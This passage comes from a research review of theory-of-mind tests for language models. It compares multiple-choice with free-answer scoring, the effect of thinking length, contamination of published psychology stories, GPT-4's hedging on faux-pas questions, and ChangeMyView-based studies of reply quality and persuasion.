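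A model can gain points by guessing among the options, so the raw scores need a correction. If a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest, its accuracy is *a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, which gives *p* = (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1). Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) use this formula in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* to compare tests with different numbers of options. You and colleagues do not correct their scores, so the last column below is a new calculation. It uses *k* = 6, assuming that a guessing model would never pick "I don't know". For Opus, the corrected score is (6 × 0.924 − 1)/5, or about 0.91.

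| Model | Own words | Seven options | Seven options, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% | 16% |

Lucky guessing could account for all of Gemini's gain, and for the gains of two smaller open-weight models. With answer options, Gemma 4 31B rose from 33% to 45% and Qwen3-32B from 25% to 37%. Corrected for guessing, their scores are 34% and 24%, almost the same as without options.

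The correction probably goes too far for GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek. It assumes that a model without the right answer picks at random, but HopToM's wrong options include mistakes that models tend to make. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong free answers and half of Qwen's were the right answer to a shorter version of the question. A model that makes this mistake will find its answer among the options and choose it rather than guess. DeepSeek would still have done worse with options than without, mostly because of the control questions, where it fell from 38.8% to 26.0%. You and colleagues suggest that options can introduce their own biases, and both smaller models did favor option A.

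Guessing cannot explain Opus's result. Elimination is a better explanation, but it would have to be very effective. If Opus knew 34% of the answers and narrowed every other question to two options before guessing, it would score 67%. To reach 92.4%, it had to pick the right option on nearly nine in ten of the questions it could not answer without the options.

Opus may have done better with options because it reasoned more when it had them to consider. You and colleagues did not ask for thinking in these runs, but a model can still work through a list in its visible response before choosing. Reasoning does help Opus. On the full-order narrative questions, step-by-step prompting raised its free-answer score from 35.2% to 59.6%. With options and no such prompt, it scored 89.2%, so step-by-step prompting would close less than half of the gap. Thinking might close more of it, since it helped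 the four models more than prompting did at fourth and fifth order. Gemini's results are a reason for caution, because step-by-step prompting helped it about as much, from 34.0% to 60.0%, but options raised its score only to 45.0%. Comparing the lengths of Opus's responses in the two formats would help test this explanation, but You and colleagues do not report them.

Models can also get information from the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three general knowledge tests without the questions. GPT-5 picked the right answer to 55.7% of grade-school science questions. In their written reasoning, models ruled out false options and tried to guess what the question had been. When they reached a right answer this way on the science test, the question they guessed matched the real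 one 83% of the time. These methods should be less useful in HopToM, where the options are rival possibilities from one story and general knowledge can't rule out many of them.

Large gains from answer options are common outside theory of mind. Raman and colleagues compared formats for 27 models on questions about mathematics, science, economics and other subjects. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw none. Working out an approximate answer and choosing the nearest option accounted for just 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right only with options. Opus's gain of 58 points is extreme, but in the usual direction.

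### Removing the options from Hi-ToM

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found the opposite for models that think. They took Hi-ToM, whose questions come with 15 options, and removed the options:

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.7% | 51.0% |

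The two Qwen rows show the same model with and without thinking, so the difference between them comes from thinking. Gong and colleagues read the models' reasoning and concluded that thinking models were matching options. The models jumped between the listed answers and looked for something in the story to justify one of them, but followed the story from beginning to end when there was no list.

To test this explanation, Gong and colleagues hid the options until a model was ready to answer. They also cut its thinking short if it ran too long. Scores improved on Hi-ToM but not on two other benchmarks, ToMBench and ToMATO, apparently because many of their questions have several plausible answers. One ToMBench question asks why a girl smiles at a friend while they watch other children play. Without the options, a model came up with the possible explanation that the two had agreed to go to the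 park, which was not one of the choices. Options may mislead a model about where an object is, but they can also indicate what kind of answer is needed.

### Whether longer thinking lowers scores

Gong and colleagues also argue that too much thinking is harmful in itself. On Hi-ToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at its highest, though the setting made almost no difference on ToMBench and ToMATO. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM came mostly at the end of very long responses. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, a bigger improvement than it got from removing the answer options.

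They also tried a more flexible rule. Thinking models often write "wait" when they are about to reconsider something, so a program counted the "waits" and made the model answer once there were too many. This raised the Hi-ToM score of one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on R1's reasoning, from 57.1% to 70.1%. Qwen3-32B's score barely changed, from 68.0% to 68.2%, and the rule made little difference on the other two benchmarks for most models.

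A simpler possible explanation for much of this is that some responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, or around 8,000 characters of English, and R1's errors on Hi-ToM peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Working through 15 options makes thinking longer, so removing them would let more responses finish. Stopping the thinking early to force an answer would have the same effect. Qwen3-8B with thinking off would hardly ever reach the limit, and removing the options did not help it.

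Unfinished responses cannot explain the whole effect. Gong and colleagues checked the wrong answers by hand and found real reasoning mistakes, such as updating a character's belief after that character had left the room. A count of the responses that reached the limit would show how much of the effect remains without them.

Hi-ToM also gives conflicting official answers to the two copies of some questions. The scores of Gong and colleagues imply 240 questions at each order, which matches Hi-ToM if both copies of every question count. If they used both copies, a model that answers the two copies alike can score at most 88.5% overall and 77% at fourth order. At its lowest effort, o3 was already within five points of that maximum. The conflict leaves little room for more thinking to raise the score, but it doesn't explain why o3 did worse with more effort.

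Other studies do not support a general rule that more thinking hurts. On HopToM, thinking tripled the average score on fourth-order questions. De Haan and colleagues compared Claude with thinking on and off, scoring both its answers and its reasoning. On their altered false-belief stories, it earned 10 of 14 points with thinking on and 7 with it off. Thinking also raised its score from 92% to 100% on questions about a long story with several characters, and made no difference to its score on the strange stories. These tests are small, but thinking did not clearly hurt in any of them. In 2023, He and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting made little difference on Hi-ToM for most models. It raised GPT-4's score from 58.1% to 59.9%, and in stories with deceptive claims it slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models.

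### How the two results could both be right

For models that aren't thinking, the HopToM and Hi-ToM results are more similar than they first appear. Qwen3-8B without thinking scored 4.7 points higher on Hi-ToM with options than without. Guessing randomly among 15 options on the questions it could not otherwise answer would add 3.3 points. On HopToM, options also raised the scores of Gemini, Gemma and Qwen3-32B by about as much as guessing would. Opus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the exceptions, with one gaining more than guessing would add and the other less.

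The real disagreement is about thinking models, and You and colleagues report no comparison of the two formats with thinking on. Opus might lose its advantage from options if it could think about every question at length, because its free answers would improve so much. Alternatively, newer models may handle options better. R1 and Qwen3 date from 2025, and Opus 5.5 from 2026.

The lists of options also differ. All of HopToM's substantive options come from the story, so the list narrows down what a model has to consider. Most of Hi-ToM's options may not appear in the story. In one question that Gong and colleagues reproduce, a green pepper is only ever in three containers, and the other 12 options are containers that don't appear in the story, so the list gives a model 15 places to choose from instead of the three it would have when answering in its own words.

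Thinking may also help more on HopToM because a full-order question there requires a separate search of the story for each layer. Most of Hi-ToM's hardest questions can be answered from one or two events, so a model can often find the answer quickly and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning.

Gong and colleagues conclude more broadly that answer options help models with formal reasoning, such as mathematics, and hurt them with theory of mind. Opus's 92.4% is a strong counterexample, whatever its cause. A fairer test would give the same models both sets of questions, with and without options, with thinking on and enough tokens to finish.

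## Psychologists' story tests answered in the model's own words

Several research groups have given models the stories that psychologists use with children and patients, and scored the written answers using the psychologists' scoring rules. Since 2023, the best scores have risen from around a schoolchild's level to nearly full marks. However, most of these stories and their answers are public.

### Models and schoolchildren

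In 2023, Max van Duijn, Bram van Dijk and colleagues compared 11 models with 73 children from two schools in the Netherlands. Van Dijk (2025) reprints the study in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*. The 37 younger children, aged seven and eight, took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and seven strange stories. In one story, a girl hopes for a rabbit for Christmas, unwraps a pile of books and says she is really happy with them. The question "Is what the girl says true?" was worth one point, and "Why does she say this?" was worth up to two. A full answer to the second question was that she didn't want to hurt her parents' feelings.

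The children's scores were low partly because the scoring gave so much weight to explanations. They averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally-Anne test and 0.23 on the second-order one. But a child who typed the right place and no reason got only 0.33, so these averages don't mean that most seven-year-olds expected Sally to look in the wrong place. The children also had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, so outscoring them was easier for the models than it sounds.

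Each story came in three versions: the original, a copy with different names and objects, and an entirely new story built on the same idea. Most of the models beat the children on first-order questions. On second-order questions only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did, and both fell well below the children when the story was entirely new. GPT-4 was close to perfect on all seven strange stories, and the larger models trained to follow instructions did about as well on new strange stories as on the originals. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the books and online forums in training data contain many examples of jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings, but far fewer of reasoning about where people will look for things.

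The older children, 36 nine- and ten-year-olds, took a test with two longer stories and true-or-false statements, some of them about nested beliefs. Nobody had published this version, so models could not have learned its answers. Among the models, only GPT-4 did well on it.

The researchers also found no real difference between the closed and open questions, as models that struggled with one kind struggled with the other. But the version of GPT-3.5 that did so well on Kosinski's first set of sentence completions scored poorly on the Sally-Anne tests here. Van Dijk and colleagues think this is probably because they asked it questions instead of giving it sentences to complete.

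### Written answers in EPITOME

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, assembled six experiments under the name EPITOME and collected human answers for all of them. To find out how much theory of mind a system can learn from text alone, they concentrated on a 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model wrote out its answers in only two of the experiments. In the other four, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

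| Experiment | GPT-3's answer | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining characters' feelings and motives in a Hemingway story | Written | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Written | 83% | 86% |
| False belief | Probabilities of two places | 74% | 83% |
| Mental states nested up to seven deep | Probabilities of two continuations | 73% | 84% |
| Recognizing indirect requests | Probabilities of yes and no | 50% | 63% |
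| Judging what "some" implies, given what the speaker has seen (two versions) | Probabilities of the numbers 0 to 3 | 25%, 45% | 59%, 73% |

GPT-3 did best relative to people on the two written tasks. The Hemingway story, *The End of Something*, follows a couple as they break up, and readers have to infer their feelings from their behavior. The markers did not know that a model had written any of the answers. GPT-3 outscored people on this story, probably because it read more accurately. It got every factual question right, and the 55 participants who also did so averaged 57% on the questions about feelings and motives, close to GPT-3's score. Another question asked for a summary, to test whether respondents would mention mental states unprompted. GPT-3 did, and people scored 42% on this question.

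On the strange stories, Jones and colleagues told GPT-3 that the character's remark was untrue before asking why the character had made it, so GPT-3 did not have to notice the lie or joke. They also dropped a person's answer if that person had not noticed that the remark was untrue, and excluded 16 of their 44 students for doing badly on control stories. GPT-3 therefore came close to a fairly attentive group of students at explaining why a character said something untrue.

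GPT-3 explained the strange stories fluently but did poorly on a task that depended on what a speaker knew. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may be asking for the heater to be turned on, but probably isn't if they know it is broken. GPT-3 treated every such remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew. Most strange stories have a familiar kind of explanation, such as sparing someone's feelings, and a model can give one without tracking who knows what.

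### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The tests covered false belief, irony, hints, faux pas and strange stories. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test online. Both people and models wrote their answers, and the researchers scored them by the rules psychologists use for people, with some changes. On the strange stories, for example, an answer got zero, one or two points, depending on how fully it explained a character's remark and whether it did so in terms of someone's mental state.

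GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were all nearly perfect on false belief. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but clearly worse on faux pas. GPT-3.5 got almost every faux pas story wrong. Llama 2, the weakest of the three on the other tests, did better than people on faux pas, with perfect scores in 14 of its 15 chats.

In one faux pas story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. The respondent has to say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, what happened in the story, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to the last question is no, since a friend would hardly have said this if she had known.

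GPT-4 recognized that the remark would hurt Jill, and in such stories it sometimes explained why in more detail than the question required. But it wrote that it was "unclear from the story" whether Lisa knew, rather than answering that she didn't. GPT-3.5 gave the same kind of answer. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker had known.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to work out what the speaker believed. They might think of several explanations, including the right one, but have no way to choose between them. Or they might work out that the speaker's ignorance was the most likely explanation but avoid saying so, which the researchers call hyperconservatism.

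To find out, they changed the last question to ask whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. A model that could not infer the belief should still fail, and one that could not choose should call both possibilities equally plausible. GPT-4 answered every story correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, although it needed a further prompt for about 3% of the stories and missed the faux pas in about 9%.

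On the original test, "didn't know" was the right answer every time, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. Llama 2 might have earned its high score this way. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael, once an awkward, lonely boy who wrote poetry at school, meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion ten years later. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't there. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks, "Do you still write poetry?", which implies that she knows who he is.

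GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 shifted their answers in the right direction for each ending, as 900 people did. Llama 2 had only appeared to outperform people on the original test. It attributed ignorance more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, but did not distinguish the neutral remark from the one that implied knowledge. It also reported an offensive remark in every version of every story, even when Amanda had only asked about the bar.

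GPT-4 remained much more hesitant than people, even though the question asked only what was more likely:

| Answers that chose neither explanation | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 of 303 | 28 of 303 | 0 of 298 |
| GPT-4 | 6 of 90 | 42 of 90 | 17 of 90 |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the time, GPT-4 was unsure in cases like whether Amanda recognizes a man when she asks if he still writes poetry. This is less reasonable than being unsure what someone knows when she has only asked for directions to the bar.

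Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could infer the speaker's belief but would not commit to it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported claims. A referee objected that such caution should also have stopped it from interpreting hints, since they too leave things unsaid. The researchers replied, in the exchange published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that the hinting test encourages speculation, while the faux pas question requires a definite answer.

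The evidence that GPT-4 made the inference itself is slightly weaker than this conclusion suggests. The second question named both explanations and asked GPT-4 to compare them, so its answer shows that it could recognize the more likely one, but not that it had thought of it when answering the first question. Strachan and colleagues also rescored the original answers, giving credit to any that mentioned ignorance as a possibility, and their conclusions did not change. If GPT-4 had usually written that Lisa might not have known, its score should have risen a good deal. They acknowledge that GPT models may not make such inferences spontaneously, the way people do to reduce uncertainty.

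A multiple-choice test could have hidden all of this. If GPT-4 had been forced to choose between "yes" and "no", it would probably have chosen "no", given its answer to the second question, and its score would have looked human. An "unclear" option would have recorded its hesitation but not its explanation of why the remark was hurtful. The written answers showed that GPT-4 understood the offense but declined to judge what the speaker knew, which led the researchers to ask the second question.

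Written answers also helped Strachan and colleagues interpret people's responses. Some participants said that nobody had said anything wrong, then explained that the speaker had forgotten. They had understood the faux pas but didn't want to blame anyone for it. Under the test's original rules they would have failed the story, so the researchers scored only the last question.

### Whether GPT-4's answer was wrong

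One referee shared GPT-4's doubts. The first draft of the paper used a different example, in which Uncle Tom makes a remark about a pie and the respondent is asked whether Tom knew it was an apple pie. The referee thought Tom might have known, and might have assumed his hosts would remember that he disliked apple pie. Something similar had happened with a banana cake to someone the referee knew.

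The researchers then checked how people had answered that story. Only 78.4% gave the official answer, the second-lowest share for any story, so the researchers replaced it in the paper with the curtains story, on which 92.2% agreed. Hardly anyone wrote that there was too little information, and people who disagreed with the answer key generally gave the other answer. GPT-4's caution was therefore unlike most people's answers, but it may have been the better judgment on a story like the pie one.

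The number of marks a model loses for this caution depends on the marking scheme. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the adult version of the faux pas test in November 2023 and found that it scored close to people. In one story, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and tells Helen that she was going to wear it to Helen's party, which was meant to be a surprise. Each story had six scored questions, including why the remark was awkward and how Helen felt. Only one asked whether Sarah had remembered that the party was a surprise, so a model that refused to commit on that question could lose at most a sixth of the marks. The researchers also wrote their prompts to discourage rambling, because the models tended to offer several possible answers in pilot tests.

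Holl-Etten and colleagues counted expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe" separately from correctness, and found them in up to 42% of GPT-4's responses. A hedged answer can be accurate but not much help. They had in mind an assistant for autistic people, who might use it to get a clear interpretation of an ambiguous remark.

The same problem affects the hinting test. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe a study by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored about 67%, although it was nearly perfect in the tests by Strachan and colleagues. In the Brunet-Gouet study, GPT-3.5 usually gave several hypotheses, often including the right one. Strict and generous markers will score such answers very differently.

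### Recent models

De Haan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the comparison with children, repeated much of it in a January 2026 paper. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, GPT-5, and Claude with thinking on and off. All of them got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and all but Grok did on the second-order ones, where Grok scored 0.67 after mixing up what two characters knew. In 2023, GPT-4 fell below the level of seven- and eight-year-olds on a newly written second-order story.

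On the strange stories, every model gave perfect answers about lies, pretending, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. The only lost marks were for sarcasm and double bluff:

| Model | Sarcasm | Double bluff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude, thinking on | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude, thinking off | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The sarcasm errors came from the story about flour on the kitchen floor. In the double-bluff story, a clever player in a game of hide-and-seek can hide behind a tree or in a shed. She chooses the shed, which hides her better but is the obvious place to look. The official explanation is that she expects the seeker to rule it out as too obvious. The models that lost marks mentioned this possibility but gave the better hiding place as her reason. Their answer is sensible, and with so few stories of each type,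 one partly credited answer is enough to lower a score to 0.83.

Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In another test by de Haan and colleagues, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude, with thinking off, wrote that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the box himself. They gave it half marks. Asking why is meant to reveal the reasoning behind an answer, but here it apparently hinted that the answer was wrong.

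People can sometimes tell a model's answer from a person's, even when both get full marks. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues had GPT-5 answer eight of the original strange stories 15 times each, and all 120 answers got full marks. Earlier, 119 of GPT-4's 120 answers had got full marks, as had 295 of 400 answers from people. The researchers then showed 1,920 people a pair of fully correct answers, one from GPT-5 and one from a person, and asked half of them to pick the AI's answer and the other half to pick the person's. Both groups did better than chance, though not as well as people had done with GPT-4's answers.

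The main clues were stylistic. GPT-5 used more punctuation and made fewer typing errors than people did, and GPT-4 also wrote longer answers. Markers may therefore sometimes recognize a model's answers without being told which they are. Length may also have helped GPT-4 under a scheme that rewards full explanations, but it cannot explain GPT-5's perfect score, because GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's.

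### Published stories and new ones

Psychologists published the strange stories in 1994 and the children's faux pas test in 1999, and papers and websites have reproduced them many times since. A model's training data therefore probably includes both the stories and discussions of the right answers. This overlap, called contamination, makes a high score hard to interpret. A referee of the paper by Strachan and colleagues compared the problem to asking for 241 × 3,728. A child who gets this right probably knows how to multiply, but a machine that has seen the answer 10,000 times may only be repeating it. The referee called published tests "the lowest bar to clear", and passing them is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than failing them would be.

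Jones and colleagues checked for contamination and concluded that GPT-3's training data did not contain their existing test sets. The method they followed gives a model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it can closely reproduce the rest. This can detect memorized text, but a model may have learned a story's plot and usual explanation without being able to recite the text.

Writing new stories is the most common precaution. Strachan and colleagues added new items to each of the four published tests, and GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the originals. This is fairly good evidence that it was not reciting answers. The researchers consider the check convincing for hints and strange stories, where the respondent has to write an explanation that fits the story. They consider it weaker for false belief and faux pas, because the stories in each of those tests follow the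 same pattern.

Llama 2 did equally well on the old and new faux pas stories. The new stories had different names and settings, but ignorance was still the right answer, so they could not reveal that the model attributed ignorance too readily. Only the stories with different endings revealed this. Rewritten strange stories have a milder form of the same problem, because a new white-lie story still calls for an explanation about sparing someone's feelings. A model that recognizes the type can therefore produce roughly the right answer.

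New stories can also end up in training data once researchers publish them. Van Dijk and colleagues posted their rewritten stories and scores online, and Strachan and colleagues posted theirs along with every answer and its mark. A model trained in 2025 could have learned from both. De Haan and colleagues reused the stories from 2023, so contamination could have contributed to the near-perfect scores on them. They wrote new stories for Ullman's alterations to avoid this problem.

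Those altered stories are a good test of whether a model follows the story or the familiar pattern. They include the two stories that the models failed, in which a moved object is in plain view when its owner returns. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The official answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase. Across both stories, GPT-5 earned half marks on two questions, and the other models earned nothing. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

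They did not give these stories to people, but Strachan and colleagues had tested 757 people on altered false-belief stories like Ullman's and found that people also failed half of the alterations. People did badly when the character could learn the truth only after coming back into the room, as in the two stories that the newer models failed. Some people may have taken "Where will he look?" to mean where he expects the object to be as he walks in.

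The referee who had made the comparison with multiplication was unconvinced by the human errors, because models seemed to do much worse than people on such alterations and the two might be failing for different reasons. Neither study settles this, but the written explanations could help. Claude wrote that Adu would look on the chest because he didn't know about the move. It didn't consider what he would see when he returned. Comparing its explanation with the reasons people give for the same mistake would help show whether they had overlooked the same thing.

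## Free replies to real people: the ChangeMyView study

Psychologists' stories have two drawbacks as tests of language models. Many of the stories are public, and the questions usually make clear whose thoughts matter. Replying to a stranger's newly posted opinion avoids both problems. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and their reasons for it, and invite others to change their mind. When a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta". Anyone who replies has to work out from the post why the poster holds the view and what might change it.

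In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-Like Reasoning?*, Amirizaniani, Martin and colleagues (2024) used the forum for an early test of theory of mind in free replies. A version titled *Can LLMs Reason Like Humans?* appeared at CIKM, a computing conference. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 and two smaller models fell well short of human theory of mind. They measured how sound the replies were and how much they resembled popular comments. They didn't measure whether the replies reflected what the poster thought, so their results support neither that conclusion nor the opposite one. Later studies of the forum have measured persuasion, which is closer to theory of mind but not the same.

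### The posts and the replies

Amirizaniani and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent posts, the oldest from February 2024, so that none could be in the models' training data. Removing posts with too few usable replies left 845. For each post, they took the five replies with the most upvotes. They then gave the posts to GPT-4, Meta's Llama2-Chat-13B and Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The prompt asked each model to imagine being a ChangeMyView user and, working step by step, write five reasoned replies that would sway the poster. A shorter prompt had produced generic and irrelevant replies.

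Amirizaniani and colleagues point out that most earlier tests used multiple-choice or short-answer questions, which are further from real life. The posts in this study express real people's beliefs and feelings, and a model can't answer by eliminating options or recognizing a familiar story.

Thinking about the reader also helps with this task. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report from January 2025, gives an example of a forum post arguing that visitors should take off their shoes by default, because shoes carry dirt and germs and hosts find it uncomfortable to ask. Evidence that most shoes are fairly clean won't do much to persuade a poster who mainly dreads asking. But the task has no answer key, so researchers need another way to tell whether a reply shows any understanding of the poster.

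### Ratings of the models' arguments

Ten graduate students in computer science rated 500 replies from each model, covering 100 of the posts. Two of them rated each reply for "reasoning correctness", which required the reply to address the post, represent the information accurately, contain no logical errors and reach a clear, well-supported conclusion.

On a five-point scale, the raters gave the same score only 45% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.35. A three-point scale raised kappa to 0.48, still below the 0.61 that the researchers considered acceptable. When the raters only had to answer yes or no, kappa reached 0.66, probably partly because they no longer had to rate how good an argument was. Two raters who would have given a reply three and five points could both answer yes, so the final ratings don't show whether an argument was adequate or excellent.

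The raters judged the reasoning adequate in 23.5% of Zephyr's replies, 28.2% of Llama 2's and 35.7% of GPT-4's. Amirizaniani and colleagues describe these figures as the raters' consensus, but 23.5% and 35.7% of 500 replies are not whole numbers. The researchers apparently left out some replies, perhaps the roughly 16% on which the two raters disagreed.

The scores look low, but the raters did not score the human replies for comparison. The popular comments might have scored no better, since they were typically about 50 words long, which leaves little room for a well-supported conclusion.

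The criterion also doesn't measure how well a reply fits the poster, so a sound argument passes even if it would mean nothing to that person. A reply that picks up on the poster's real worry can fail because its logic is loose. The ratings may therefore show that the models argued badly without showing that they misunderstood the poster.

### Telling the models what the poster feels

For a second round, Amirizaniani and colleagues added the poster's emotion and intention to the prompt, along with the post's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). They call this "prompt tuning", though they did not train the models further. The raters then scored new replies to the same 100 posts, and no rater saw the same post twice.

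| Replies with adequate reasoning | Zephyr-7B | Llama2-Chat-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 23.5% | 28.2% | 35.7% |
| With emotion, sentiment and intention added | 29.4% | 35.1% | 43.2% |

Amirizaniani and colleagues conclude that adding mental states improves the models' theory of mind. But other programs supplied these mental states, and the models did not infer them. This is like telling a child that Sally thinks her marble is in the basket, then asking where Sally will look. A correct answer would show that the child can use the information, but not that they could have worked it out.

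The information was also of doubtful quality. A classifier trained on Reddit comments gave each post the most likely of 28 emotion labels. The researchers then sorted those labels into three groups to get the sentiment, so it added little to the emotion. Most posts came out as neutral.

The intention came from a classifier trained on requests to task assistants, such as booking a flight or checking a bank balance. Its 150 categories were not designed to cover why someone holds an opinion or wants it challenged. When the classifier matched a post to none of them, the researchers used the words in the post that had contributed most to that result. The "intention" may therefore often have been a few words that were already in the model's input.

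A more favorable reading is that models understand more about a poster than they use, and that the labels prompted them to use it. The labels came from the post, so a model could have inferred much the same without help. Testing this reading would require a control in which the model received another poster's emotion and intention. If its replies improved just as much, the content of the labels would not explain the gain. The new prompt also repeated the instruction to think step by step, which could have helped by itself. Prompting a model to consider another person can also improve its results without any accurate inference about that person, as it did for DeepSeek and Gemini in the work-or-shirk game.

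Amirizaniani and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that it remains uncertain whether models consider mental states without an explicit prompt. They leave this question for future work, but it is the more important one for a test of theory of mind, since people who post on a forum don't label their mental states.

### Similarity to popular replies

The researchers also compared the models' replies with the human ones for all 845 posts, using four automatic measures. ROUGE-L compares wording, while BLEURT, BERTScore and MoverScore are meant to compare meaning. For each post, they compared each of a model's five replies with all five human replies, kept the highest score, and then averaged these scores.

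With the original prompt, the models were close together. GPT-4 came first on all four measures, but its BERTScore was 0.593 against Zephyr's 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding information about the poster raised most of the scores. For ROUGE-L, the results were:

| Information added to the prompt | Zephyr-7B | Llama2-Chat-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.244 | 0.279 |
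| Sentiment | 0.244 | 0.250 | 0.286 |
| Emotion | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.291 |
| Intention | 0.299 | 0.291 | 0.300 |
| All three | 0.312 | 0.299 | 0.357 |

GPT-4's score rose by 7.88 percentage points in total, which the paper reports as 7.88%. Relative to its starting score, this is a 28% improvement.

GPT-4's final score is also uncertain. The paper's table lists 0.357 for ROUGE-L and 0.480 for BLEURT, but its text lists 0.327 and 0.472. The reported gains match the table. However, when the researchers added the three kinds of information separately, GPT-4's ROUGE-L gains totaled 0.040. The combined gain would be 0.048 using the text's figure and 0.078 using the table's, which is nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. The other two models gained less from the combination than the sum of their separate gains, so the lower figure may be correct.

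The bigger problem is that we can't tell what a good score would be. Amirizaniani and colleagues conclude that the models' replies still differ considerably from human reasoning, but they don't report how similar the human replies were to one another, which they could have calculated by comparing each popular reply with the other four.

People may write good replies to the same post that share hardly any words. One reply to the post about shoes might say that some visitors need supportive footwear, and another that a sign by the door would save the host from asking. If human replies scored about 0.28 against one another, GPT-4 would already have matched that score with the original prompt, and a rise to 0.357 would mean that its replies resembled people's replies more than those resembled one another.

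The scoring also doesn't require a range of arguments. It compares each reply only with its closest human match, so a model could write five versions of the same popular argument and score well on all of them.

The gain from adding the intention may have an equally simple explanation. If the intention often consisted of words from the post, the prompt highlighted the post's key terms. Human replies probably use those terms too, so a model that repeats them would score higher on ROUGE-L without understanding the poster any better.

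Even a perfect match with the popular comments would not show that a model had understood the poster. Any reader can upvote a reply, and may do so because it is funny or expresses what they already think. Replies that had won a delta would have been a better comparison, because deltas come from the poster, though a model could still resemble those replies in style alone. The researchers also found that people's replies expressed a wider range of emotions than the models' did, including anger and sadness. This too is a difference in style, and may not reflect a better understanding of the poster.

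### Ratings of persuasiveness

OpenAI used the same forum to test how persuasive its models were. It showed human evaluators a post with a reply from either a person or a model, and asked them to rate the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, it calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI calls this the model's percentile relative to humans.

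In January 2025, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all fell between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The next month, OpenAI's *deep research system card* gave the same range for deep research, a system that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI saw no model clearly above the 95th percentile.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models reply much worse than people do. GPT-4o is newer than the GPT-4 that Amirizaniani and colleagues tested, but the comparison with people probably matters more. OpenAI had evaluators rate human replies on the same scale, and the model's reply usually scored higher. Human replies might also have scored below GPT-4's 35.7% for adequate reasoning if the graduate students had rated them, although a persuasive reply isn't necessarily well reasoned.

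OpenAI (2025) left the ChangeMyView test out of its system card for GPT-4.5, also published in February 2025. It explained that real-world persuasion depends not only on good writing but also on factors such as how a message is personalized, how widely it spreads and how often people see it. That April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous capabilities, reduced the risks it tracks to three areas and dropped persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. The ChangeMyView scores therefore describe models that are now about two years old.

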